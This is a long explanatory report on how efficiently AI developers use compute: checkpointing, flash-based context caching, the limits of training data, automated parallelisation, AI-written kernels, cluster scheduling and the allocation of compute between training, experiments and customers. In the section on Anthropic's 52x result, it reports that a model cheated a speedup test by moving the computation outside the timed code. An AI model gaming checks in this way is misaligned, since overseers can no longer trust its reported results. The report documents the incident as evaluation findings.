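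Developers can avoid most of this by copying the state into CPU memory and writing it to storage while training continues, so the chips wait only for the copy. Salpekar and colleagues report that a GPU needs about 60 milliseconds to fetch 1 GB of optimiser state from CPU memory. If copying in the other direction is as fast, 1,024 GPUs could copy a 15 TB checkpoint into CPU memory in about 0.9 seconds.

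If a server breaks permanently, however, the data in its memory is lost too. *PHOENIX* (2026) criticises earlier in-memory methods for assuming that the saved copy would survive the failure. To guard against this loss, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, places backups on machines that are unlikely to fail together. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

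Software can also cause delays that faster drives wouldn't fix. ByteDance's *MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes runs on text, images and video in which saving the data loaders' positions took 6 to 20 minutes. Preparing the data in advance and saving it in the background cut this to about 800 milliseconds. The first checkpoint after a restart also took about 15 minutes, until the team began reusing the plan for writing it.

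Chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without crashing, and checkpoints may then preserve the damage, however often the run saves. Numerical faults like these interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven machines after investigations that took hours to days. Recovering from such an error may require a checkpoint older than the latest one, in which case the run loses more work than Young's formula predicts.

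### Keeping conversations on flash

During inference, storage can hold some of the data that would otherwise occupy HBM. Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, is much slower than HBM but also much cheaper. When an agent waits for a tool or a user stops typing, the provider can move that conversation's context cache to flash and load it back when the conversation resumes. The chip still needs the cache in HBM while it generates text, so flash makes room for more conversations but doesn't speed up generation.

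Reading the cache from flash saves time only if that is faster than recomputing it. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model with a context of 142,000 tokens, the cache took up about 23 GB, and an H200 at peak speed needed about ten seconds to rebuild it. Flash therefore has to deliver more than about 2.3 GB a second. One system in the 2026 benchmark read 454 GiB a second from three storage machines with 16 drives each, or about 10 GB a second per drive. At that rate, one drive would be faster than recomputing on an H200, and three would be faster than recomputing on a chip ten times as fast.

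The benchmark now tests this use. Everpure's system read cached context at 1,623 GiB a second for 51 client machines, about 34 GB a second each. At that speed, one machine could restore the 23 GB cache in 0.7 seconds, about 15 times faster than the H200 could rebuild it. The test also produced 33,403 tokens a second on a 70-billion-weight Llama model with the cache entirely on storage. These results don't show how much a provider would gain over recomputing the cache, because they include no run without the storage.

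Agents could make context caching one of storage's heaviest loads. An H200 handling three long conversations, at the 104 tokens a second calculated earlier, would finish a median answer from the AgentX coding benchmark about every four seconds. If every new turn began by loading 23 GB from flash, the chip would need about 5.4 GB a second, nearly as much as a B200 reads in the image-training test. This is an upper bound, because providers can keep a cache in faster memory during short pauses. SNIA's *Discussion and Analysis of the MLPerf Storage Benchmark Suite* (2025) also predicts that large caches will shift inference's bottleneck towards storage.

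Capacity matters too. A 15 TB drive holds about 670 such caches, and ten million idle conversations would fill 230 PB, slightly more than Aurora's entire storage. A shortage of flash would therefore raise the cost of serving agents, but caching can still save money at much higher flash prices. If flash costs $200 per TB and lasts five years, and an H200 rents for $3 an hour, keeping a 23 GB cache for an hour costs about a hundredth of a cent, and rebuilding it costs about 0.8 cents. Caching then saves money if the user returns within about 80 hours, or within about 26 hours if flash prices triple. These prices are illustrative and leave out the machines and network around the drives. If flash became more expensive, providers would probably delete the caches of idle conversations sooner.

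### How much data is left?

Raw text takes up little storage. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed. At four bytes per token, that text would fill 2 PB, less than 1% of Aurora's storage. But the web's 10 trillion seconds of video would take up about 6,000 PB at 0.6 MB per second, nearly 30 times Aurora's capacity.

The supply of text is a more serious limit than storage space. Epoch AI expects the amount of text on the web to grow by only about 50% by 2030, while training runs on the current trend need 2.2x more each year. Its estimate of 500 trillion tokens could be as low as 100 trillion, counting only collections already compiled, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Training on all 500 trillion would allow a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the Chinchilla rule.

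Grok 4 gives a rough idea of how much of this margin developers have used since. If xAI had spent all of its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on fresh text in Chinchilla proportions, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, nearly three times the largest known dataset of 2024 but only a twelfth of the indexed web. If training compute grew 5x a year from there, runs would exhaust the web's text in the second half of 2028. In 2024, Epoch estimated that this point was about five years away, assuming growth of 4x a year.

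Images, video and audio could postpone the limit. Epoch AI estimated that images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens and audio another 50 to 100 trillion. Allowing for uncertainty about quality and reuse, it put the total available by 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year, the largest runs would reach the lower figure in mid-2028 and the upper one in 2033.

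The top of that range depends on generous assumptions. Epoch's illustration starts with 2 quadrillion text tokens and 4 quadrillion from images and video, and assumes the total will double by 2030. It then discards 80% as low quality and trains on the rest ten times. Without the repetition, about 2.4 quadrillion tokens would remain. It is also unclear whether a token of video teaches a model as much about language or reasoning as a token of text, and Epoch found too little research to settle this.

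Developers can also have models generate their own training data. Meta did this late in Llama 3's training, while teaching the model to follow instructions. For each prompt, the latest model generated between 10 and 30 answers, a second model scored them, and Meta trained on the best. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a computer can run each version of a program against a set of tests and discard those that fail.

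Training in reinforcement-learning environments reads almost nothing from storage, because the run produces its data as it goes. An environment supplies a task and an automatic check, such as a broken program and its tests, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to attempts that passed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go this way from games against itself, without human examples. These runs rely instead on HBM and on the CPUs that run the checks.

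Self-made data can therefore make up for a shortage of text, but it requires more computing power. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough good text for a run would take about as much computation as the run itself. With computation growing 5x a year, doubling the total would delay the trend by about five months without stopping it. But Epoch called its estimate very speculative, and as of 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for the main training run of a leading model. If the checks are unreliable, extra computation may stop improving the data, and models that train too heavily on their own output can get worse. Mathematics and programming have quick, reliable checks, so a shortage of human text should matter less there than in fields where only an expert can judge the answer.

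## How much more can automated parallelisation gain?

How parallelisation software splits a training step affects how much of the chips' speed the run can use. In *AutoParallel*, Wang, Purandare and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 32 GPUs. They fixed the split of one or two matrices in each layer and let a planner choose the rest. The 11 resulting plans took between 365 and 790 milliseconds per step, a 2.2-fold difference.

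### Four ways to split a model

Suppose eight chips train a model with four layers, each a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix. At one byte per weight, each layer takes up 100 MB and the model 400 MB. Each step trains on 8,000 tokens, and each layer outputs 10,000 one-byte numbers per token, or 80 MB for the whole batch.

When training is split by data, every chip holds the whole model and trains on 1,000 tokens. To average the gradients, each chip then receives seven eighths of 400 MB twice, first as partial sums and then as finished sums, or 700 MB in all. Engineers can save memory by having each chip store only an eighth of the weights and fetch the rest just before use. The traffic stays at about 700 MB if the chip keeps the fetched weights until the backward pass.

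In a split by tensor, each chip holds an eighth of every matrix, 50 MB in all, and processes all 8,000 tokens. It produces only an eighth of each layer's output, so it must receive the other 70 MB before the next layer can start. Data passes between layers at three points, once forwards and once backwards, so each chip receives 420 MB per step. These six exchanges happen one after another, which makes this kind of split very sensitive to latency. Doubling the batch size would double the traffic, but it would not change the traffic in a split by data.

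**By pipeline stage.** Each chip holds one layer and passes its results to the next chip. Four layers can occupy only four chips, so the other four train a second copy. A chip in the middle of a pipeline receives 80 MB of results and gradients from its neighbours, plus 100 MB to average its layer's gradients with the other copy. But the later chips have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the early ones run out of work first. If the batch goes through in one piece, each chip is idle 75% of the time. With *B* pieces and *s* stages of equal length, the idle share is

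(*s* − 1) / (*B* + *s* − 1)

or about 16% for 16 pieces.

A model can be split **by expert**. Suppose each layer has eight experts of 100 MB and each token uses one of them. The model is eight times as large as one with a single such expert per layer, but the arithmetic per token is the same. Each chip holds one expert from every layer and sends most of its tokens to experts on other chips, which send back the results. If one expert attracts twice its share of the tokens, its chip takes twice as long and the other chips have to wait.

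| Split | Weights stored per chip | Data received per chip and step | Main source of idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | 400 MB | 700 MB | One large exchange at the end of the step |
| By tensor | 50 MB | 420 MB | Six exchanges in sequence |
| By pipeline stage, two copies | 100 MB | 180 MB | Start and end of the pipeline |
| By expert | 400 MB of a 3,200 MB model | About 140 MB | Uneven demand for experts |

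Large runs combine these splits. Meta trained 128 copies of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, with each copy spread over 16 groups of eight. Each group handled some of the layers and divided each matrix among its eight GPUs. For very long texts, developers can also give each GPU a different part of the text.

### Letting a program choose

Even the four-layer model has many possible plans, and a real model has thousands of operations, each of which engineers could split in several ways. *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) made the search for a plan manageable by dividing it into two levels. It splits individual matrices or batches among groups of chips with fast links, and it arranges the groups into a pipeline, which sends less data over the slower links between them.

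Within a group, Alpa uses an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each possible split of each operation gets a variable that is 1 if the plan uses it and 0 if not, and exactly one variable per operation must be 1. The solver minimises

cost of every operation as split + cost of rearranging data between operations

Because of the second term, all the operations must be planned together. The fastest split for one layer can leave its output in the wrong arrangement for the next, and rearranging it may take longer than the time the split saved.

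A second method, dynamic programming, assigns layers to groups. It solves small versions of the problem, stores the answers and builds larger solutions from them. For a pipeline that processes the batch in *B* pieces, Alpa minimises

sum of all stage times + (*B* − 1) × time of the slowest stage

Suppose one chip takes 2 milliseconds to process a piece of the batch in each of a model's first three layers and 6 in the fourth. With eight chips, giving two to each layer produces stages of 1, 1, 1 and 3 milliseconds, so a step with 16 pieces takes 6 + 15 × 3 = 51 milliseconds. If four chips share the first three layers and the other four take the last, both stages take 1.5 milliseconds and the step takes 3 + 15 × 1.5 = 25.5. Putting all eight chips in one group would take 24 milliseconds if splitting the work within a group added no communication time. A pipeline can be faster when that communication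 is slow.

To find the best arrangement, Alpa needs to know how long every run of consecutive layers takes on every size of chip group. The four-layer model has ten such runs, and eight chips allow groups of one, two, four or eight, so there are 40 cases. Alpa then limits how long the slowest stage can take, finds the fastest pipeline within that limit, and repeats this with higher limits until raising the limit can no longer improve the result.

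Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on up to 64 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. On models like GPT-3, it matched Megatron-LM, Nvidia's hand-designed system, and slightly beat it in several set-ups. Alpa's plans closely resembled the best manual ones, which suggests that experts had already found most of the available gain. On mixture-of-experts models, Alpa ran 3.5 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed on two servers and 9.7 times as fast on four. These speedups mostly reflect DeepSpeed's lack of pipeline parallelism for these models, which mattered more because the servers were connected by slow 25 Gbps links. On an image model that had no manual plan, Alpa achieved 80% of ideal scaling on four servers.

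### Compilers in 2025 and 2026

Automatic planners haven't displaced manual plans in the four years since. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the planners' design. Many ran outside PyTorch, the framework most developers use, produced plans that engineers found hard to inspect or change, and worked badly with other optimisations. Alpa, for example, can only handle computations whose data sizes are known in advance, but in a mixture-of-experts model the number of tokens sent to each expert changes with every batch.

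Newer tools work inside the developer's existing software. *AutoSP* (2026) extends PyTorch's compiler to split long sequences. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), written for Huawei's Ascend chips, bases its plan on the role each set of weights plays in the model, so engineers don't have to write new rules for every model design. *Learning to Shard* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to plan inference, choosing both how many chips each kind of split gets and how to split each operation.

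AutoParallel, which Meta published in October 2026, also produces an ordinary PyTorch program. Engineers write the code that routes tokens to experts, and AutoParallel plans the operations around it. It doesn't plan pipelines.

Wang and colleagues compared AutoParallel with expert-written plans in 14 set-ups of 8 to 128 H100s. AutoParallel was faster in nine, by up to 18.3%, and at most 3.6% slower in the other five. The average gain was 3.6% overall, but about zero in the four set-ups with 128 GPUs. Some of the difference may come from how the two programs were compiled, because the researchers didn't separate this effect from that of the plans. The expert plans came from TorchTitan, a public PyTorch project, and leading developers may have better ones.

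Some of the plans differed from anything in the expert recipes. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, AutoParallel changed how the chips exchange data after the attention step, which relates each token to the others in the text. When eight chips share a copy of the model, the new exchange sends an eighth as much data as the usual one. It also requires each chip to fetch an entire weight matrix, but the chip can do this while computing something else.

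The gain from replanning was much larger. A plan made for texts of 2,048 tokens was almost as good as a fresh one at 4,096, but the fresh plan was 41.5% faster at about 8,000 tokens and 51.3% faster at 32,000. Making a new plan took less than 40 seconds. Automation therefore seems most useful to teams that change their models or data often and can't afford a specialist each time.

Planning gets harder as runs combine more kinds of split. For the small Llama model, the exact integer program grew from 341,000 variables with two kinds to 12.2 million with three, which took 30 minutes to solve. With four kinds, the software couldn't set up the problem within an hour. AutoParallel plans each kind of split separately, then searches for improvements near the combined plan. This took under four minutes with four kinds, and it matched the exact solution in all three cases small enough to check.

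Leading developers have the strongest reason to keep tuning parallelisation plans by hand. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4's run would have taken roughly 340 million H100-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, a plan that saves 1% is worth about $7 million, enough to pay for a team of specialists. Testing plans costs far less, though it is still expensive for smaller teams. Wang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study that spent about $469,000 trying 3,306 plans for Llama models on up to 512 H100s. Nearly half the plans ran out of memory.

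### How close large runs come to peak speed

Better parallelisation plans can only recover speed that a run is currently wasting. Meta reported that Llama 3 training reached 38% to 43% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed on 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. In 2024, ByteDance reported 55% of peak speed for a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs. Developers seldom publish this figure, and neither result comes from a run at the scale of Grok 4.

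In 2026, Wang and colleagues measured a 70-billion-weight Llama model processing 101,000 tokens a second on 128 H100s. As a rough check, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token puts this at about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about a third of the chips' combined peak. The true share is somewhat higher because the rule leaves out part of the attention step. By the same method, the 8-billion-weight model reached about 35% of peak on eight chips and 25% on 64, where each chip had half as much of the batch to work on.

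None of these figures account for time lost to failures. With the 93% goodput that Jouppi and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5, a run that reached 40% of peak while working would average about 37% overall. Perfect software could make a run at 40% of peak at most 2.5 times as fast.

### AI systems that tune the code

Engineers can also speed up the kernels, the small programs that carry out a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one chip. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the matrices in one of Gemini's kernels, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

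Amdahl's law explains why total training time fell by a much smaller percentage than the kernel's running time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own time, so this one must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training run. To shorten training by 10%, AlphaEvolve would need similar speedups in kernels that together take up about half of the run.

Other projects have since reported improvements of a similar size on code that was already reasonably fast:

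- *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes an agent that cut matrix multiplication time on Ascend chips by 6.55%, only by changing how the program divides the matrices.
- *CAKE* (2026) reports an average speedup of 1.33x for one matrix kernel on Nvidia's B200. For one matrix size the new kernel was at first slower than the original, and further work brought it to 1.02x.
- *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports gains of about 1.3x and 1.2x on encryption code. The larger gain came from rearranging data in a way that Google's compiler handled better.
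- *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports gains of 1.5x to 2x in a case study of Meta's production workloads, and says the work took hours instead of weeks.

Such numbers depend heavily on the starting point. In *KernelShift* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a matrix kernel for the Apple M4 chip. It began with simple code that ran at 0.4% of the speed of KleidiAI, an expert-written library. After 29 tool calls, the new kernel reached 93.5%, a speedup of more than 230x that still left it slower than the expert version. This could be very valuable for chips that lack good software, because agents could make new hardware useful sooner, but they wouldn't speed up a chip whose kernels experts have already tuned.

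### Anthropic's 52x

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives intermediate results of 16.5x for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34x for Opus 4.6.

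These averages exclude runs in which the model cheated. In at least one, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, leaving only a lookup to be timed. Anthropic's staff checked the highest-scoring runs by hand.

The result shows that models have become much better at finding inefficiencies in a short program. But a large training run can't gain 52x. Its engineers have already removed the obvious waste, and a run at 40% of peak can speed up by at most 2.5x. A thousand chips also spend time waiting for one another, and rewriting the code on each chip doesn't make the links between them faster. Testing is harder too, because a change that slightly harms learning may become visible only after a large run has used days of computing time, whereas checks on a small script give an answer at once.

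Another task in the same system card shows that the multiplier means little on its own. Models had to speed up a kernel, and Anthropic equated a 200x gain with about eight hours of human work. In the training task, eight hours of work corresponds to at most a few-fold gain. The difference reflects how much room for improvement each program had at the start.

### Agents at work on real infrastructure

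OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without human help. The success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds a rate of 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train or take tests. It also relays OpenAI's warning that the rates may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers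 hand over. OpenAI sells the agents and estimated the rates itself, so the differences between tasks are probably more informative than the rates themselves.

Agents therefore do worst in one of the areas where better software would save the most computing power. They succeed on kernels, where speed can be timed and correctness tested exactly. Serving software, however, has many interacting parts, and a change that speeds up one may slow down another or fail only under heavy load.

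Even when agents can't do the work alone, they can help engineers do it. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the company's serving software and cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%. If that is right, the same budget serves 1.25 times as many requests. OpenAI doesn't separate the model's contribution from its engineers'. The gain is of the same order as the improvements to individual kernels, but it applies to the whole cost of serving.

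## How much more can scheduling and resource allocation gain?

Better parallelisation speeds up a run on the chips it already has. Companies also lose computing power when chips sit idle, which the scheduler is meant to prevent. An AI developer shares its chips between large training runs, many smaller experiments and the models that serve customers. Each job comes with a request, such as 2,048 chips for three days, and the scheduler may have to interrupt a running job to make room for a new one.

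### Where idle chips come from

A queue of waiting jobs keeps chips busy as long as one of the jobs fits on the free chips. Suppose a cluster has 3,000 free chips, the first job in line needs 4,000, and another 1,000 chips will come free in six hours. If the scheduler holds the 3,000 chips for that job, it wastes 18,000 chip-hours. Most schedulers would therefore let smaller jobs run first if they are expected to finish within those six hours. This depends on good estimates of running time, because a small job that overruns delays the big one.

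Free chips can also be too scattered to use. If 100 eight-chip servers have one free chip each, the cluster has 100 free chips but no room for a job that needs a whole server. Broken machines reduce capacity further, and *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) notes that high failure rates force operators to buy spare equipment.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts these spares as idle compute, along with downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Its sample disclosure lists 7% of a company's compute as idle, but that number is made up for illustration. Inference also leaves chips idle because a provider needs enough of them for its busiest hour. If peak demand is twice the average and the chips do nothing else, half of them are idle on average. Running research jobs on them in quiet hours helps, provided those jobs can stop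 at short notice.

Uninstalled chips may be the largest loss. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were working if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. When the world's stock of chips grows 2.6x a year, installing them three months sooner gives a one-time increase of about 27% in the number working.

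### Pollux, a scheduler that measures learning

Ordinary schedulers give each job the number of chips its owner asked for, and owners often guess badly. In 2021, Qiao, Choe and colleagues presented a scheduler called Pollux that chooses the number itself and changes it as the job runs. It relies on the critical batch size *c*, the batch size that gets half of the largest possible progress per step. Compared with a starting batch of *b*₀ examples, each example in a batch of *b* contributes

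(*c* + *b*₀) / (*c* + *b*)

times as much progress. Pollux multiplies this efficiency by the number of examples processed per second. Qiao and colleagues call the product goodput, though the word has a different meaning for large training runs.

Suppose a job starts with batches of 1,000 examples. Eight GPUs together process 8,000 examples a second, and each step takes another 0.1 seconds for communication.

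| Batch size | Examples per second | Useful examples per second, early in training (*c* = 3,000) | Useful examples per second, later (*c* = 30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,444 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| 2,000 | 5,714 | 4,571 | 5,536 |
| 4,000 | 6,667 | 3,810 | 6,078 |

Early in training, the best of these batch sizes is 2,000, because larger batches lose more by wasting examples than they gain by reducing communication. Later, the best is 4,000, and the job can use extra GPUs more efficiently.

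Pollux repeats the following cycle while jobs run:

1. A program attached to each job records how long steps take with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, and estimates *c* from how much the gradients vary.
2. From these measurements it predicts the job's goodput on any number of GPUs, using the best batch size for each.
3. Every minute, the central scheduler generates many possible ways to share out the GPUs, keeps the best ones, and alters and combines them to look for better ones.
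4. It scores each job by its speed relative to what an equal share of the cluster would give it, and averages the scores so that slow jobs count for more. Moving a job costs points, because the job has to save its state and restart.
5. Jobs move to their new GPUs and adjust their batch sizes and learning rates.

In tests with real jobs on 64 GPUs and in simulations, Pollux cut the average completion time by 37% to 50% compared with the best earlier schedulers, even when those schedulers were given ideal settings for every job. Completion time includes waiting in the queue, so a 50% cut doesn't mean the cluster did twice as much work. The method suits many modest jobs better than one huge run, which keeps thousands of chips for months and would lose time each time it was moved. It could still help with experiments, which use most of the research compute at the companies for which there are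 estimates.

### A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote

Google's experience suggests that better scheduling may gain little on clusters that engineers have already tuned for years. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had written a new rule for Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The rule addresses stranded capacity, which arises when a machine has run out of memory but still has free processors, or the reverse.

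For each machine that could take a job, let *p* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

−(*p* + *m* + *p*/*m* + *m*/*p*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *p* and *m* are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly.

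Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 16 cores and 64 GB free, it would use a 0.25 share of each, and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 8 cores and 128 GB free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125, and the score is about −4.9. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 4 cores and 112 GB free, and much of that memory might go unused.

Google DeepMind said that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. That is valuable for a company of Google's size, but computing power growing 2.5x a year increases by 0.7% in less than three days. The figure covers Google's whole fleet, and the rule deals with processors and memory in ordinary servers, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI chips could gain from better scheduling.

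### Optical switches make large jobs easier to place

Hardware can make scheduling easier too. Chips in Google's pods link directly to their neighbours, and on TPU v2 and v3 a job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent ones were free. According to Jouppi and colleagues, finding enough adjacent free chips gets sharply harder as jobs get larger. If every second block in a row of eight is free, half of the chips are idle, but a job that needs two neighbouring blocks can't start.

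Google's optical circuit switches, in use since TPU v4, remove this restriction between its 64-chip blocks. Each block is a cube with four chips along each edge and fits in one rack. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, which the switches can connect to any other cube in the pod. A 128-chip job can therefore use any two free cubes, however far apart they are.

An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, or 144 cubes. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips, a popular size, on 32 cubes each. That leaves 16 cubes to replace broken ones, which is why Google didn't choose a power of two for the pod size.

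In a rough calculation where each host computer independently works 99.9% of the time, all 512 hosts in a fixed group of 32 cubes work at once only about 60% of the time. But on average only about two of the pod's 144 cubes have a broken host, so with the spares the scheduler can nearly always find the 128 good cubes needed for four 32-cube jobs. If hosts worked only 99% of the time, about 21 cubes would be out of service on average, and the pod could usually run only three such jobs.

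The 16 spare cubes make up 11% of the pod. The scheduler could run small jobs on them and preempt those jobs when a large job needs a replacement cube.

The switches also shorten installation. Engineers had to install and test all 1,024 chips and every cable in a TPU v3 pod before it could run anything, so one late part delayed the whole pod. Since TPU v4, Google has put each cube into service as soon as its own chips and cables are ready.

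Jouppi and colleagues don't say how much utilisation rose as a result. As far as they know, only TPUs use these switches, so other companies may still be able to make this gain, which Google has largely made already.

### Goodput falls as runs grow

Once a job has its chips, the share of its time spent on useful work, called goodput, depends on failures. Jouppi and colleagues give goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run. The share of time lost therefore rose from 3% to 7%, though the two goodput measures are similar but not identical.

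Eliminating every failure would have made the Gemini 2.5 run about 7.5% more productive. Failures could cause much larger losses in bigger runs. Meta estimated that goodput would be 44% for 100,000 GPUs that all restart together. Better recovery and checkpointing will probably do more to keep goodput from falling as runs get larger than to add to growth.

### Training, experiments and customers

Schedulers carry out priorities that people set, and the most important one is how much compute goes to the final run that produces a model, to the experiments before it, and to customers. Final runs get surprisingly little. Writing for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share of research and development (R&D) spending on compute at three companies:

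| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each final run as

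FLOP / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main part of training. The results are uncertain. Hailuo 02, a video model, made up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, with an interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind those models.

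All three shares are well under 30%, but only OpenAI trains models at the frontier, and its figure is for 2024. Epoch AI also excludes derisking runs, the trial runs that prepare for a final run, and including them would raise the share.

The figures measure spending rather than the number of operations performed. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs took 10% of the spending and ran at 40% of peak speed while everything else ran at 20%, final runs would perform about 18% of the operations.

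Companies that lag behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI notes that testing whether a new method works at larger scale takes a lot of compute.

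Inference has been taking a growing share of cloud spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion, or roughly three-quarters, went to R&D. It spent $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI cites a projection that R&D would take about $9 billion of that, or 55%. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI cites a report that $4.1 billion of this went to training models, which leaves about $2.7 billion for inference.

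Some of this compute is hard to move between uses. About a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 served customers who reached Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control these chips, in which case it couldn't switch them to research.

Companies also rent chips to each other. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Reallocation like this lets the fastest-growing developers temporarily increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five.

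A company might also reallocate compute to slow AI progress. Dean and Larsen propose that developers move chips from research to customers, with auditors checking the accounts. In their example, the share of compute for research that makes models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while customers get 51%. Some disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures for tracking that pace. About 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it classed as capability work anything that advanced safety and capability equally.

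### The ceiling on all these gains

The gains from running chips better have a limit, because no chip can do more than its peak speed. The useful share of a cluster's capacity is

utilisation × goodput × share of chips allocated to jobs

The table compares a plausible cluster with a very well-run one. All the percentages are illustrative.

| | Plausible today | Very good | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
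| Utilisation within a run | 45% | 75% | 1.67x |
| Goodput | 93% | 98% | 1.05x |
| Share of chips allocated | 80% | 95% | 1.19x |
| Useful share of peak capacity | 33% | 70% | 2.1x |

A 2.1x gain equals about ten months of growth at 2.5x a year, the pace that Bogaart and colleagues report for chip sales. If engineers spread the gain over five years, growth would rise from 2.5x to about 2.9x a year, then fall back to 2.5x. Even a perfect cluster would gain only 3x, or about 14 months of growth.

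Most of the 2.1x comes from utilisation, which depends mainly on parallelisation, memory and links. Goodput and allocation, the parts that scheduling and recovery can improve, together contribute only 1.25x, or about three months of growth. 75% utilisation is ambitious, since the best published figure for a large training run is 55%.

Some clusters have more room to improve than the example suggests. For reinforcement learning, which generates most of its data by running the model, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5% to 20% of peak speed, and their appendix gives an even lower range. A company that moves compute from ordinary training to reinforcement learning would therefore start well below 45%. But much of the lost speed comes from waiting for memory, which a better scheduler can't fix.

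This ceiling applies to operations, but what ultimately matters is what models can do with them. If a new model gives equally good answers with half the arithmetic, a cluster can serve twice as many people. Researchers can then look for further savings, and the formula doesn't limit how often they find them.

Allocation between uses is harder to classify, because its gains are limited at any one time but can recur. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. Devoting its whole compute budget to them would have given them about 14 times as much compute, but only once, and it would have ended the experiments that make final runs worth doing. When one more chip would be equally useful in each use, moving chips between uses gains nothing. But each discovery can change the best allocation and make further gains possible.

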